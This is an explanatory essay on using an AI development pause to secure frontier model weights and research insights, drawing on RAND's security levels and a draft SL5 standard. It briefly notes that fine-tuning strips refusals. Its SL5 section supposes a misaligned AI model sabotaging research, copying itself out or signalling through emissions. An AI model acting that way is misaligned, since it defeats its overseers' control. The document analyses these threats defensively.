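# Using an AI pause to secure frontier model weights and AI labs

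## Model weights, the attackers, and what a pause would change

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training sets these values, which determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. The companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time, mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Foreign intelligence services, criminals and some competitors would like a copy.

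AI labs probably need years of preparation to keep out the most capable states, and models dangerous enough to need that protection may arrive before any lab is ready. A pause in frontier development could in principle give labs that time. "Pause" here means a halt to training, or to other work that would produce more capable models, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds. But labs might not use the time for security, since a company with a product to sell may prefer to work on the product.

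### What a thief gets

In a 2024 study of weight security, the research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Reproducing the weights honestly takes chips, training data and know-how, while a thief needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which might be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

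The theft is also permanent. A company can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot change or delete weights on somebody else's machine. The owner still has the original file and may not notice the theft, while the thief can make more copies for the price of storage. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had already leaked irretrievably. It cited a Meta language model that spread online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

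A stolen model lacks most of what makes the commercial version safe to sell. Some safeguards sit outside the model, including filters that screen requests and answers, logs, and staff who close abusive accounts. These cover only the developer's own systems, and the thief runs the weights elsewhere. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), anyone who has the weights can trivially disable or bypass such add-ons. The paper deals with models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but a thief is in the same position as someone who downloads them.

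Other safeguards are part of the weights. Developers train a model to refuse, say, a request for help with a biological weapon. Further training (fine-tuning) can remove that refusal, and it costs far less than building the model did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, observed that safeguards are easier to remove once someone holds the weights. Researchers have also tried to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the results as hiding the knowledge more than deleting it, since fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art methods. Sturdier techniques are in development. One, which researchers have so far shown only at small scale, would confine risky capabilities to a separate module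 that the developer holds back at release. It would do less against theft than against misuse of an open release, because a thief could also steal the module from the developer's servers.

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which helps defenders somewhat because copying them out of a network is slow and fairly conspicuous if anybody is watching the traffic. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are harder to contain. An engineer can remember an architecture, and many more people need to know it than need access to the weights. RAND left these insights out of its study partly for those reasons.

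### The attackers and the five security levels

RAND sorted attackers by skill, money and access into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level (SL) to match each.

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs (OC1), such as hobbyist hackers and people who launch crude attacks at no particular target.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2), who put in moderate effort or cast a wide net.
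- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3), an insider being someone who already has legitimate access, for instance a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies (OC4), of a kind that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states (OC5), which mount only a handful of these.

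The top security level has a weaker definition than the others, with "could plausibly be claimed" in place of "likely". Some of the experts RAND interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything SL3 requires and more.

The most capable attackers have many ways to reach the weights besides ordinary hacking. RAND's list includes bribing or blackmailing staff, getting an agent hired, tampering with equipment before delivery and breaking into the building. Strong protection against one of these does not make up for weak protection against another, so a company with excellent software defences still has poor security in practice if it has forgotten a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. The need to cover every route is a large part of why the higher security levels involve so much work, some of which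 RAND thought might take years.

### What the public knows about theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed case, as of December 2025, of anyone stealing weights from a closed developer, meaning one that does not publish its weights. No confirmed theft from a closed frontier developer seems to have come to light since, although two episodes from the autumn of 2026 come close enough to need examining.

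Intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, twice that October. In the first break-in, they used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company's investigation found they had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 林 (2026), writing for a Taiwanese news service in *警惕AI資安風險*, specified that the models were incomplete model weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group.

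Criminals probably obtained partial model weights belonging to customers of a hosting company, but nothing in the accounts suggests that any came from a frontier model. SL3 is meant to stop attackers of this kind, so the case provides little evidence about state attackers. It does show how slowly such facts come out. 林 recounts that the company's original notice, in early October, said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, and that the correction took about a month.

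The other episode concerns copying a model without stealing its weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Distillation means sending a model many requests and training another model on the answers. This produces an imitation, sometimes a good one, without access to the original weights. Storing the weights in an isolated vault would not prevent this, and neither would a pause in training if the existing models stayed on sale.

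The lack of confirmed thefts is fair evidence that criminals and leakers have not stolen frontier weights, since they usually have to sell, publish or make threats to benefit from a stolen model. It is weak evidence that states have not, because an intelligence service gains most when nobody finds out. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND added that most of the advanced groups behind such attacks persist for years before they are discovered. The public record would therefore look much the same whether no state had yet made a serious attempt on a frontier developer or one had succeeded in 2025.

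### Kinds of pause

People use the word "pause" for several measures that affect the risk of theft in quite different ways. A pause in training prevents new weights from being created. A pause in internal use leaves the finished model on the company's servers but stops staff from using it, especially for research into its successor. A pause in release lets staff use the model but withholds it from customers.

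Thieves can steal a model's weights before its release if they can reach a copy. RAND's benchmarks cover five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's own use, the online service for customers, and copies that run on another organisation's premises. A release pause rules out the last two for the new model, which helps somewhat by reducing the number of machines that hold its weights, but it does not delay the creation of weights worth stealing.

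A pause in internal use can delay that day indirectly, because companies increasingly rely on their newest models to do AI research. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for such research. He estimated that if the rule covered every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty either way (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

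The effect of a pause also depends on how many companies take part, because a company that pauses alone delays only its own next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, if one company paused alone for a year, a rival would finish a comparable model first, possibly with weaker security, and a thief could steal that model instead.

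If all the American companies paused together, that problem would go away, but after a year or so Chinese developers might well have comparable models of their own. The Chinese state would then gain little by stealing American weights, though other states and criminal groups would still gain a great deal. Whether this counts as a failure of the pause depends on the purpose of securing the weights.

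Lifland concludes that very low risk requires many years of slowdown and therefore, most likely, an agreement with China, though he worries less about theft than about whether anyone can make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and argues for a slower pace instead. The disagreement is partly about words, since Anthropic had just delayed a training run by at least six weeks, which is a short pause by the definition used here.

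A pause can end after a fixed period or when a condition is met, such as having a working SL5 system. Everyone can plan around a fixed period, and outsiders can verify when it ends. But it ends whether or not the security work is complete, so a company can wait it out without doing the work. A condition gives companies a reason to finish, but somebody has to decide whether it has been met. RAND described judging real systems against its benchmarks as challenging and even controversial, and a company that is losing money every week will be inclined to interpret the condition generously. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls whenever a government has the power to block training or release on grounds of risk, but still supports giving governments that power.

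During a training pause, companies would still compete to sell the models they already have. They could take customers from each other with lower prices, more capacity or better products built on existing models, and they could use the chips that would have trained the next model to serve more users. Security makes this harder. Customers expect the service to be available at all hours, which limits how far a company can isolate the weights, and RAND warned that SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. A pause would stop the next model from competing with security for money and attention, but it would not by itself remove the commercial pressure that leads companies to underinvest in security.

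### Work, effort and lead time

Five variables help to separate these effects. Let S be the security work left to do, in years at the present level of effort, and let D be the years until a model exists that needs the protection. P is the length of the pause, and k is the effort during the pause relative to now, so k = 2 means work at double speed. L is the longest lead time, which is the calendar time that the slowest measure, such as building a facility or designing a chip, needs however many people work on it.

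Suppose first that the pause postpones the model by its full length. The defenders then have D + P years altogether. During D of those years they work at the present rate and complete D years' worth; during the other P years they complete kP. Security is ready in time if both of these hold:

D + kP ≥ S

D + P ≥ L

The pause must therefore last at least (S − D)/k years to get the work done and at least L − D years to cover the lead time, so its minimum length is the larger of the two. An illustrative case is S = 5, D = 2 and L = 4, though nobody has measured any of the three.

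| Effort during the pause (k) | Years of pause for the work | Years of pause for the lead time | Shortest sufficient pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 years |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 years |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 years |

If effort stays the same, the pause has to last three years. Doubling the effort cuts the work to a year and a half, but the pause still has to last two years because of the lead time. In this example, raising effort beyond k = 1.5 doesn't shorten the pause any further. The top row shows the risk if companies move engineers from security to sales. At half the present effort, the same protection requires a six-year pause.

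The lead-time condition assumes that the slow measures start today. If nobody orders the facility until a pause begins two years from now, its four-year lead time falls entirely within the pause, and extra effort cannot shorten it. RAND similarly advised that an organisation that must move up several security levels within a few years may need to identify the measures that cannot be rushed and start them alongside the easier ones.

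The value of k does not closely follow the budget either, because security engineers with experience of state attackers are scarce, newcomers take time to learn a system, and each person who gets access to the weights is another possible insider threat. S can also grow if attackers improve while the defenders build.

Another assumption is that a pause of P years postpones the model by P years. This fails if research continues, because the company comes out of the pause with better methods and needs less time to reach the dangerous model. If two years of research during the pause save six months of work afterwards, the model arrives after three and a half years instead of four, and the two-year pause that was long enough at k = 2 falls half a year short of the lead time. The loss can be far larger. Lifland modelled a six-week delay to pretraining, the long initial run that produces a new model,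 while other research continued. The delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure he considers slightly too low.

The calculations also depend on D being greater than zero. If a model that warrants SL5 protection is already on a company's servers, halting training does not postpone it, and the only ways to shorten its exposure are to finish the security work sooner or to take the weights out of use.

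## The RAND report of 2024 and the five-year estimate

The best-known estimate of how long it would take to protect weights from the most capable states is five years. It comes from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which also set out the SL1 to SL5 scale. RAND put more than a year of work into the report, but its chapters show very little work on the estimate.

### How RAND built the scale

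Six people wrote the report, five at RAND and one at the security company Pattern Labs. They relied mainly on interviews with experts, 32 of them according to the methods chapter and 31 according to the conclusion. By the methods chapter's count, fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four had previously worked at such companies, so more than half knew the problem from the inside. Six others came from the security industry, six were government specialists in national security, and two studied insider threats. The national security specialists were the most likely to have seen a top-priority state operation up close, but they were a small minority and presumably could not share all they knew.

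The team listed 38 ways to steal weights and looked for a real attack in which each had worked. It kept a method without public evidence if several experts vouched for real cases, or if most of those who commented thought it new but likely. Some of the methods are cheap. Anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 that gives its owner remote control of a computer once someone plugs it in.

The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on the chance that a single operation would succeed against an ordinary technology company with only SL1 defences. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are the team's judgement of where expert opinion centred. The team threw out any claim that known attacks contradicted.

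RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack method it guards against. Eight methods scored 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs defences against them only at SL4 and above. RAND adjusted the lists of defences after further rounds of consultation.

This procedure gives the weakest evidence about OC4 and OC5 attackers, the ones that a security pause would mainly guard against. The experts mostly agreed about what attackers up to OC3 can do but disagreed about the two higher levels. Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from a machine's power use, timing or noise) were among the most disputed. RAND also warned that its scores might be too low, since so many state attacks stay secret.

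### What changes between SL3 and SL5

RAND roughly estimated the resources of each class of attacker, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprinted the estimates. An OC3 operation is comparable to ten professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. An OC4 operation is comparable to about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and an OC5 operation to about 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion. Moving from SL4 to SL5 therefore means defending against an attacker with up to a hundred times the money.

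| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of protection | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| How staff reach the weights | Software interfaces that make copying hard | Specialised hardware that also limits how fast data can leave | Supervised access for everyone, with almost no outside connections |
| Where the weights sit | Dedicated devices under central control | Isolated storage with reduced communication | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |
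| Suppliers | Security-minded purchasing | Audited hardware and approved software only | In-house or extremely reliable sources only |

SL3 is meant to minimize the ways an intruder or a dishonest employee can get to the weights. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the report's lead author estimated that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs that took security most seriously. Nevo gave the example of a chief executive with 50 employees, each of whom is 98% certain not to steal the weights. The chance that none does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not.

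The calculation assumes the employees act independently, and the 98% is a guess about how well anyone can know 50 colleagues, not a measured rate of theft. Raising it to 99.9% for each employee lowers the chance of a leak to about 5%. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Nevo gets around the dispute by letting people keep their access but restricting what they can do with it. Staff could run only approved programs on the weights, or they could run any program with a limit on how fast it sends out data. He suggested 100 bits per second, which he thinks is about as much as a person can take in. At that rate, copying out one terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) would take roughly 2,500 years. A thousand such connections at once would take only two and a half years, so the limit has to cover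 the total output as well as each user's.

At SL4 this limit moves from software into hardware, because RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose chips at the critical points. The experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

Arithmetic explains the growing number of layers. If an attacker has a chance p of getting through each of n independent layers, the chance of getting through all of them is p to the power of n. With p at 0.5, an attacker gets through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% and eight layers 0.4%. But leading states hold stocks of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, which raise p. With p at 0.9, an attacker gets through even eight layers 43% of the time. These values of p are illustrative, and real layers are seldom fully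 independent, since several may depend on the same administrator or chip.

RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible", but the part it considered infeasible was protecting a model from the top states while the model is connected to the internet. The benchmark leaves out anything that needs novel research or whose feasibility is unknown, and a company can keep weights on an isolated network if customers are not using them. Protecting a connected model would take new hardware, something like the security chip in a phone, which would hold the weights and let out only the model's answers. A pause that also took the most dangerous model off sale would avoid this part of the problem, though the company would lose the revenue.

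### Where the five years come from

The five-year figure comes from the summary of RAND (2024), which states that developing, implementing and deploying the measures needed against the top attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". The summary then gives examples of these measures: physical limits on bandwidth, hardware that guards the weights while the model runs, and isolated networks for training and research. RAND thus offered five years as an example of a significant time. The seven chapters after the summary do not derive the figure, and the conclusion mentions only that some efforts may require years.

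The five-year estimate was circulating before RAND's final report came out. In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave a talk that he later published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish 2024). He said RAND thought some of the necessary research and development might take "as long as five years". He was presenting RAND's ten-page interim report of 2023, and he had also talked with two of its authors. The estimate probably came from either the report or those conversations, but it is unclear which.

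VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* mentions about 40 attack methods in the interim report, so the report was already fairly far along. It could plausibly have included the five-year estimate too, but that would not show how RAND derived the estimate.

The two versions also differ in what the five years cover. RAND's estimate runs through to deployment. Ladish first gave five years as an upper figure for part of the research and development, then said later in the same talk that reaching SL5 could take five years. He added that he did not know enough to judge the estimate and would love it to be wrong.

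Anyone planning a pause would need to know how much of RAND's five-year estimate is work that extra effort could speed up and how much is fixed lead time. RAND did not break the estimate down this way.

It is also unclear when the five years start. RAND advised companies to begin soon and doubted that they would without prompting, so the period presumably starts when someone begins serious work. If it started in mid-2024, it would end in mid-2029.

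RAND judged that companies could carry out most of the urgent measures it listed within about a year if they prioritised them. These measures, which frontier companies had not fully put in place, included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, running insider threat programmes and hiring outside teams to attempt a theft. A short pause could therefore be quite useful for reaching a solid SL3 but do very little to protect against the most capable states.

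Later estimates are shorter, but they measure something different. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry, which she leads with Phil Reiner of the policy institute IST. It aims to give American labs the option of deploying SL5 within three years, by about May 2028. This is a target set by people who badly want to meet it, and labs could have that option without having deployed SL5. Thiergart thought the work had to happen within one to two years, and that the field was probably about three years late.

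On her dates, protection would arrive one to two years after it was needed. If RAND's five years started in mid-2024, the gap would be two to three years. If effort stayed the same, a pause would have to last at least about that long. Neither figure deserves much weight on its own, since one is an illustration and the other an ambition. But both gaps are years long, so a pause of a few weeks seems unlikely to close them.

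Thiergart also explained why the labs cannot simply copy the way governments protect secrets. American security clearances take too long for the industry, many key technical staff are not citizens, and strict separation of information would slow research too much. Moving the supply chain into the United States would also take too long. The task force therefore has to invent substitutes.

A long pause would ease some of these constraints. A lab that was not racing to train its next model could wait for clearances and could more easily have its researchers work in separate groups. It would still have to decide what to do with skilled staff who could never get a clearance.

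### How far the labs have got

Public estimates of the labs' current security levels are informed guesses. In February 2024, Ladish put most labs between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. He thought a few of the most advanced were perhaps doing some of SL4, while some frontier labs remained far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, rates the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3.

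If all three are right, the labs have advanced about half a security level in two years. RAND observed that each level takes significantly more money and effort than the last, so at that rate SL5 would be well over five years away.

The comparison is shaky, however, because the estimates come from three sources that used no common standard and could easily disagree by half a level. Effort has also grown. Ladish recalled that he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team in 2022, and that by early 2024 the team had a few dozen people and planned to double.

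Even a rating of SL3 may overstate some companies' security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group of users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through access given to an outside contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but under RAND's SL3 benchmark, suppliers should be about as secure as the company itself. If the account is accurate, the contractor did not meet that standard.

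### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND's experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Their disagreement over SL4 and SL5 was conceptual. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Nevo rejects both positions, but he is a good deal closer to the pessimists. He told Rodriguez and Harris that the evidence clearly rules out the idea that standard industry practice is enough. One of his examples is the SolarWinds attack, which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers planted hidden access in a software update that 18,000 organisations downloaded, used it to install spying tools at more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went unnoticed for about 14 months. He called the opposite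 view, that nothing can stop such attackers, only slightly overstated. His evidence against it is that states are known to have wanted certain secrets and failed to get them.

More interviews would probably not settle the matter, because so few people have seen the relevant attacks. Companies deal with tens of thousands of low-level attacks a year and know them well, but intelligence agencies have sometimes been many years ahead of public knowledge.

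Nevo's example is differential cryptanalysis, a technique that could break most ciphers then in existence. Researchers published it in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that its staff had known of the technique since the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the NSA. A lab cannot design a specific defence against a technique it has never heard of, so it can only add layers of security and hope that some hold.

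This makes it difficult to know when a lab has reached SL5. The usual test is to hire a red team, a group of experts who try to break in, but no company will hire one with 1,000 people and $1 billion. Nevo proposes giving a smaller team advantages to compensate, such as working passwords, the design of the security system and a few cards that let it declare a barrier beaten. Ladish thinks a convincing test needs government attackers, who are better than commercial testers and can do things that would be illegal for a company, like planting spies. A pause meant to end once SL5 worked would depend on such tests.

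The goal is clearer when stated as a probability. Suppose SL5 meant that a top-priority operation had an 85% chance of failing over two years. If three states each tried, with independent chances of success, all three would fail only 61% of the time, and one success is enough to lose the weights for good.

Even 85% is ambitious for a file that a company uses all day. A state could also use more than the thousand people that RAND specified for OC5. According to RAND, an FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Whether SL5 is attainable therefore depends partly on whether "top priority" means one of a state's most important cyber operations of the year or a theft that the government ranks alongside its own survival.

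The other doubt is whether companies would accept the measures. RAND's list for SL5 includes a completely isolated network and also "strict limitation of external connections" to it, which implies that there will be some. Each connection will have a good business reason. A company under pressure could easily adopt a weaker version of the benchmark and call it equivalent, and extra time would not prevent that.

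If the pessimists are right, a pause that ends only when SL5 is ready might never end, but the security work could still be worth doing. Nevo argues that better security raises the resources an attacker needs, so fewer organisations can succeed, and Thiergart is confident that labs can at least make attacks much more expensive. If the benchmark works as RAND intends, a pause that ended at a well-tested SL4 would keep out everyone except the few states able to mount an OC5 operation, which are also the states best placed to train comparable models themselves.

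### What remains exposed once the weights are safe

A lab with perfectly secure weights would still need to protect its algorithmic insights, meaning ways to train a model, improve it after training and run it more cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed these in their July 2026 study.

The study drew on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten of them in person. It follows the earlier report's design, defining five "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker. Six of the 44 attack methods it lists are specific to insights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or getting a researcher to reveal them in conversation.

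Insights are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a single one can be tiny. A page of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits. At a limit of 100 bits per second, an attacker would need 2,500 years to copy out a terabyte of weights but only four minutes to copy out that page.

Workshop participants thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a lab cannot count on its most important ideas being too long to reveal in a conversation.

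Stealing insights often takes little skill. The experts judged that even amateurs could use several methods, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend mostly on mistakes by the defender. They worried most about people, including staff who accidentally reveal something at a conference.

People have already obtained information of this general kind without needing access to a model's weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design.

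The main defence is to divide up the knowledge. At the second insight level, the company informally shares insights only with the teams that need them. By the fourth level, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee can reach only one. At the fifth, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, remote work on the insights ends, the company restricts travel, and some researchers might have to live on site.

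These rules interfere with research more than weight security does, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts largely agreed about the costs but not about whether the benefits justified them. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproofed and shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

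Time is also a constraint here, because the isolated facilities at the top level need specialised construction, accreditation and possibly coordination with the government, all of which can take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also treat weight security as the foundation, so protecting the insights requires work beyond protecting the weights.

Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately but that newer models will overtake, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power if it stole all the insights it was missing.

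The thief would still need chips, data and capable engineers. Most criminals don't have these, so they would have to sell what they took to someone who does. For a state with a large AI industry, the methods could be worth more than the weights of any single model.

If labs stop training large models during a pause but continue their research, they build up methods that they are not yet using. A rival outside the pause could steal those methods and train the model that the labs had agreed to postpone, and securing the weights would not prevent this. Halting the research too would stop the labs from accumulating more methods, but researchers could still pass on what they already know as easily as before.

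## The draft SL5 standard: which work a pause could speed up

RAND left open how much its five-year timeline could be shortened by extra effort. The best evidence on that comes from the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart and Reiner lead. In March 2026, the group published the first draft of a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft covers only measures with long lead times, which a lab has to plan years before it needs them.

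The Task Force, a non-profit effort, began work in March 2025. A small core team leads about 100 technical specialists from frontier labs, government and data-centre companies, and a separate group of security executives advises. The Task Force wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page about the project, gives three to six months for the switch.

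Under the plan, a lab would put up the buildings, order the chips and vet the staff in advance, then work more or less normally until it decided that a model needed full protection. The preparation takes years, but the switch to full protection could fit within a six-month pause.

The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the present path, automated AI research will probably come before SL5. Thiergart and colleagues mainly had in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research, and they cite Amodei's January 2026 estimate that this point might be one to two years away. If labs have the option of SL5 at the start of 2028 and take six months to switch it on, protection arrives 6 to 18 months after Amodei's dates. If they have the option only at the end of 2029, the gap is two and a half to three and a half years. All these dates are guesses by people with a stake in them.

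The leading labs are also far from SL5. The Financial Times reported in early December that two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

### Who and what the standard is for

The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, about 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure and access that state has built up over decades. Besides the weights, Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the model's outputs (which a rival could use to imitate it). They also count a misaligned AI model as an insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the building, but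 they leave measures specific to that threat for later versions.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open problem whether anyone could keep running models at SL5 at all. The draft SL5 standard lets the lab's own staff and AI researchers use the protected model, but nothing on the protected network is open to customers or the rest of the public, because the draft expects a model that can automate research to be valuable mostly inside the company. A lab could presumably keep selling less capable models from ordinary servers.

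SL5 suits a pause better than it first appears, because a lab that has withheld its newest model from sale has already accepted one of the design's largest costs.

### The design

The draft's outer network, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the outside world. It can span several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the traffic. One site could be an office in San Francisco, which matters because, as Thiergart observed in her talk, frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert to live next to a data centre. But the office would have to meet the same building rules as the data centre.

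The weight enclaves are inside the outer network and are the only places where anyone may use the protected weights, whether to train, fine-tune or run the model or to study its internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network connects one enclave directly to another. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave, so people carry anything too large for that limit on encrypted drives. These restrictions could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres, because the sites have to exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that couriers might carry the updates once a day, but they call the idea speculative.

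Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may program interactively there. Researchers, and AI models that write and run their own experiments, can still try unreviewed code elsewhere on the outer network, as long as it stays in a confined environment with few privileges. This division is a large part of how the draft is meant to keep research going.

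The buildings follow rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, there are no windows unless a safety code requires them, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones stay outside. Shielding blocks radio signals, since an attacker can learn a lot from the emissions of a working computer. The racks that hold protected models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues also want this shielding because an advanced model might learn to communicate by varying its own emissions.

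AI chips (accelerators) have to protect the model even from the computer they are plugged into. The chip must receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally and encrypt the results before sending them out. It must also resist physical tampering, refuse unsigned code and prove to a remote party what software it is running (attestation). Current chips don't meet all of these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protections depend on the computer's main processor, and commercial vendors do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. Current chips also lack a defence against an attacker who leaks data by combining individually permitted operations.

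The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and people at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, including one from the top level.

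Suppliers are assessed continuously, and their obligations extend to subcontractors. The lab inspects critical hardware for counterfeits and tampering, using X-rays where useful. New data from outside stays in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review anything the screening flags.

To reach SL5, a lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which later versions of the draft are meant to add.

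### Sorting the measures by what limits them

Thiergart and colleagues classify every measure in the draft as having a long lead time. They single out construction, hardware procurement and building organisational capability as work a lab cannot do at short notice. They do not rank the measures by how much extra staff would speed them up, so part of the sorting below is inference.

| Measure | What mainly limits its speed | What a pause could add | Basis for the placement |
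|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access to weights | Staff time and tolerance for slower research | Useful progress in weeks | Inferred, partly from RAND's one-year list |
| Code review and signing | The same | Useful progress in months | Inferred; the draft counts it as long-lead |
| Limits on outbound data | The same | Useful progress in months | Inferred; the draft counts it as long-lead |
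| Shielded buildings | Construction | Calendar time only | The draft's own |
| Security features in chips | Manufacturers' design cycles | Calendar time only | The draft's own |
| Staff vetting | Investigations, privacy law, perhaps government help | Mostly calendar time | Long-lead in the draft; the limits are partly inferred |
| Changes of supplier | Contracts and scarce alternatives | Mostly calendar time | Long-lead in the draft; the limits are inferred |
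| Detecting poisoned data | An unsolved research problem | Unknown | The draft's own |

The inferred placements of code signing and outbound limits could be wrong. A device that caps the speed of a connection is fairly simple, and signing code is ordinary practice in much of the software industry, but researchers have to reorganise their work around both. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short forum post for a chief information security officer, compares this to finding a market for a product. The security team offers engineers a safer way to reach the weights, the engineers say it slows them down too much and go back to the old route, and the team works on the next version. Several rounds of this could easily take a year. A pause would shorten the process if staff with no training deadline put up with a clumsy first version for longer and reported its faults.

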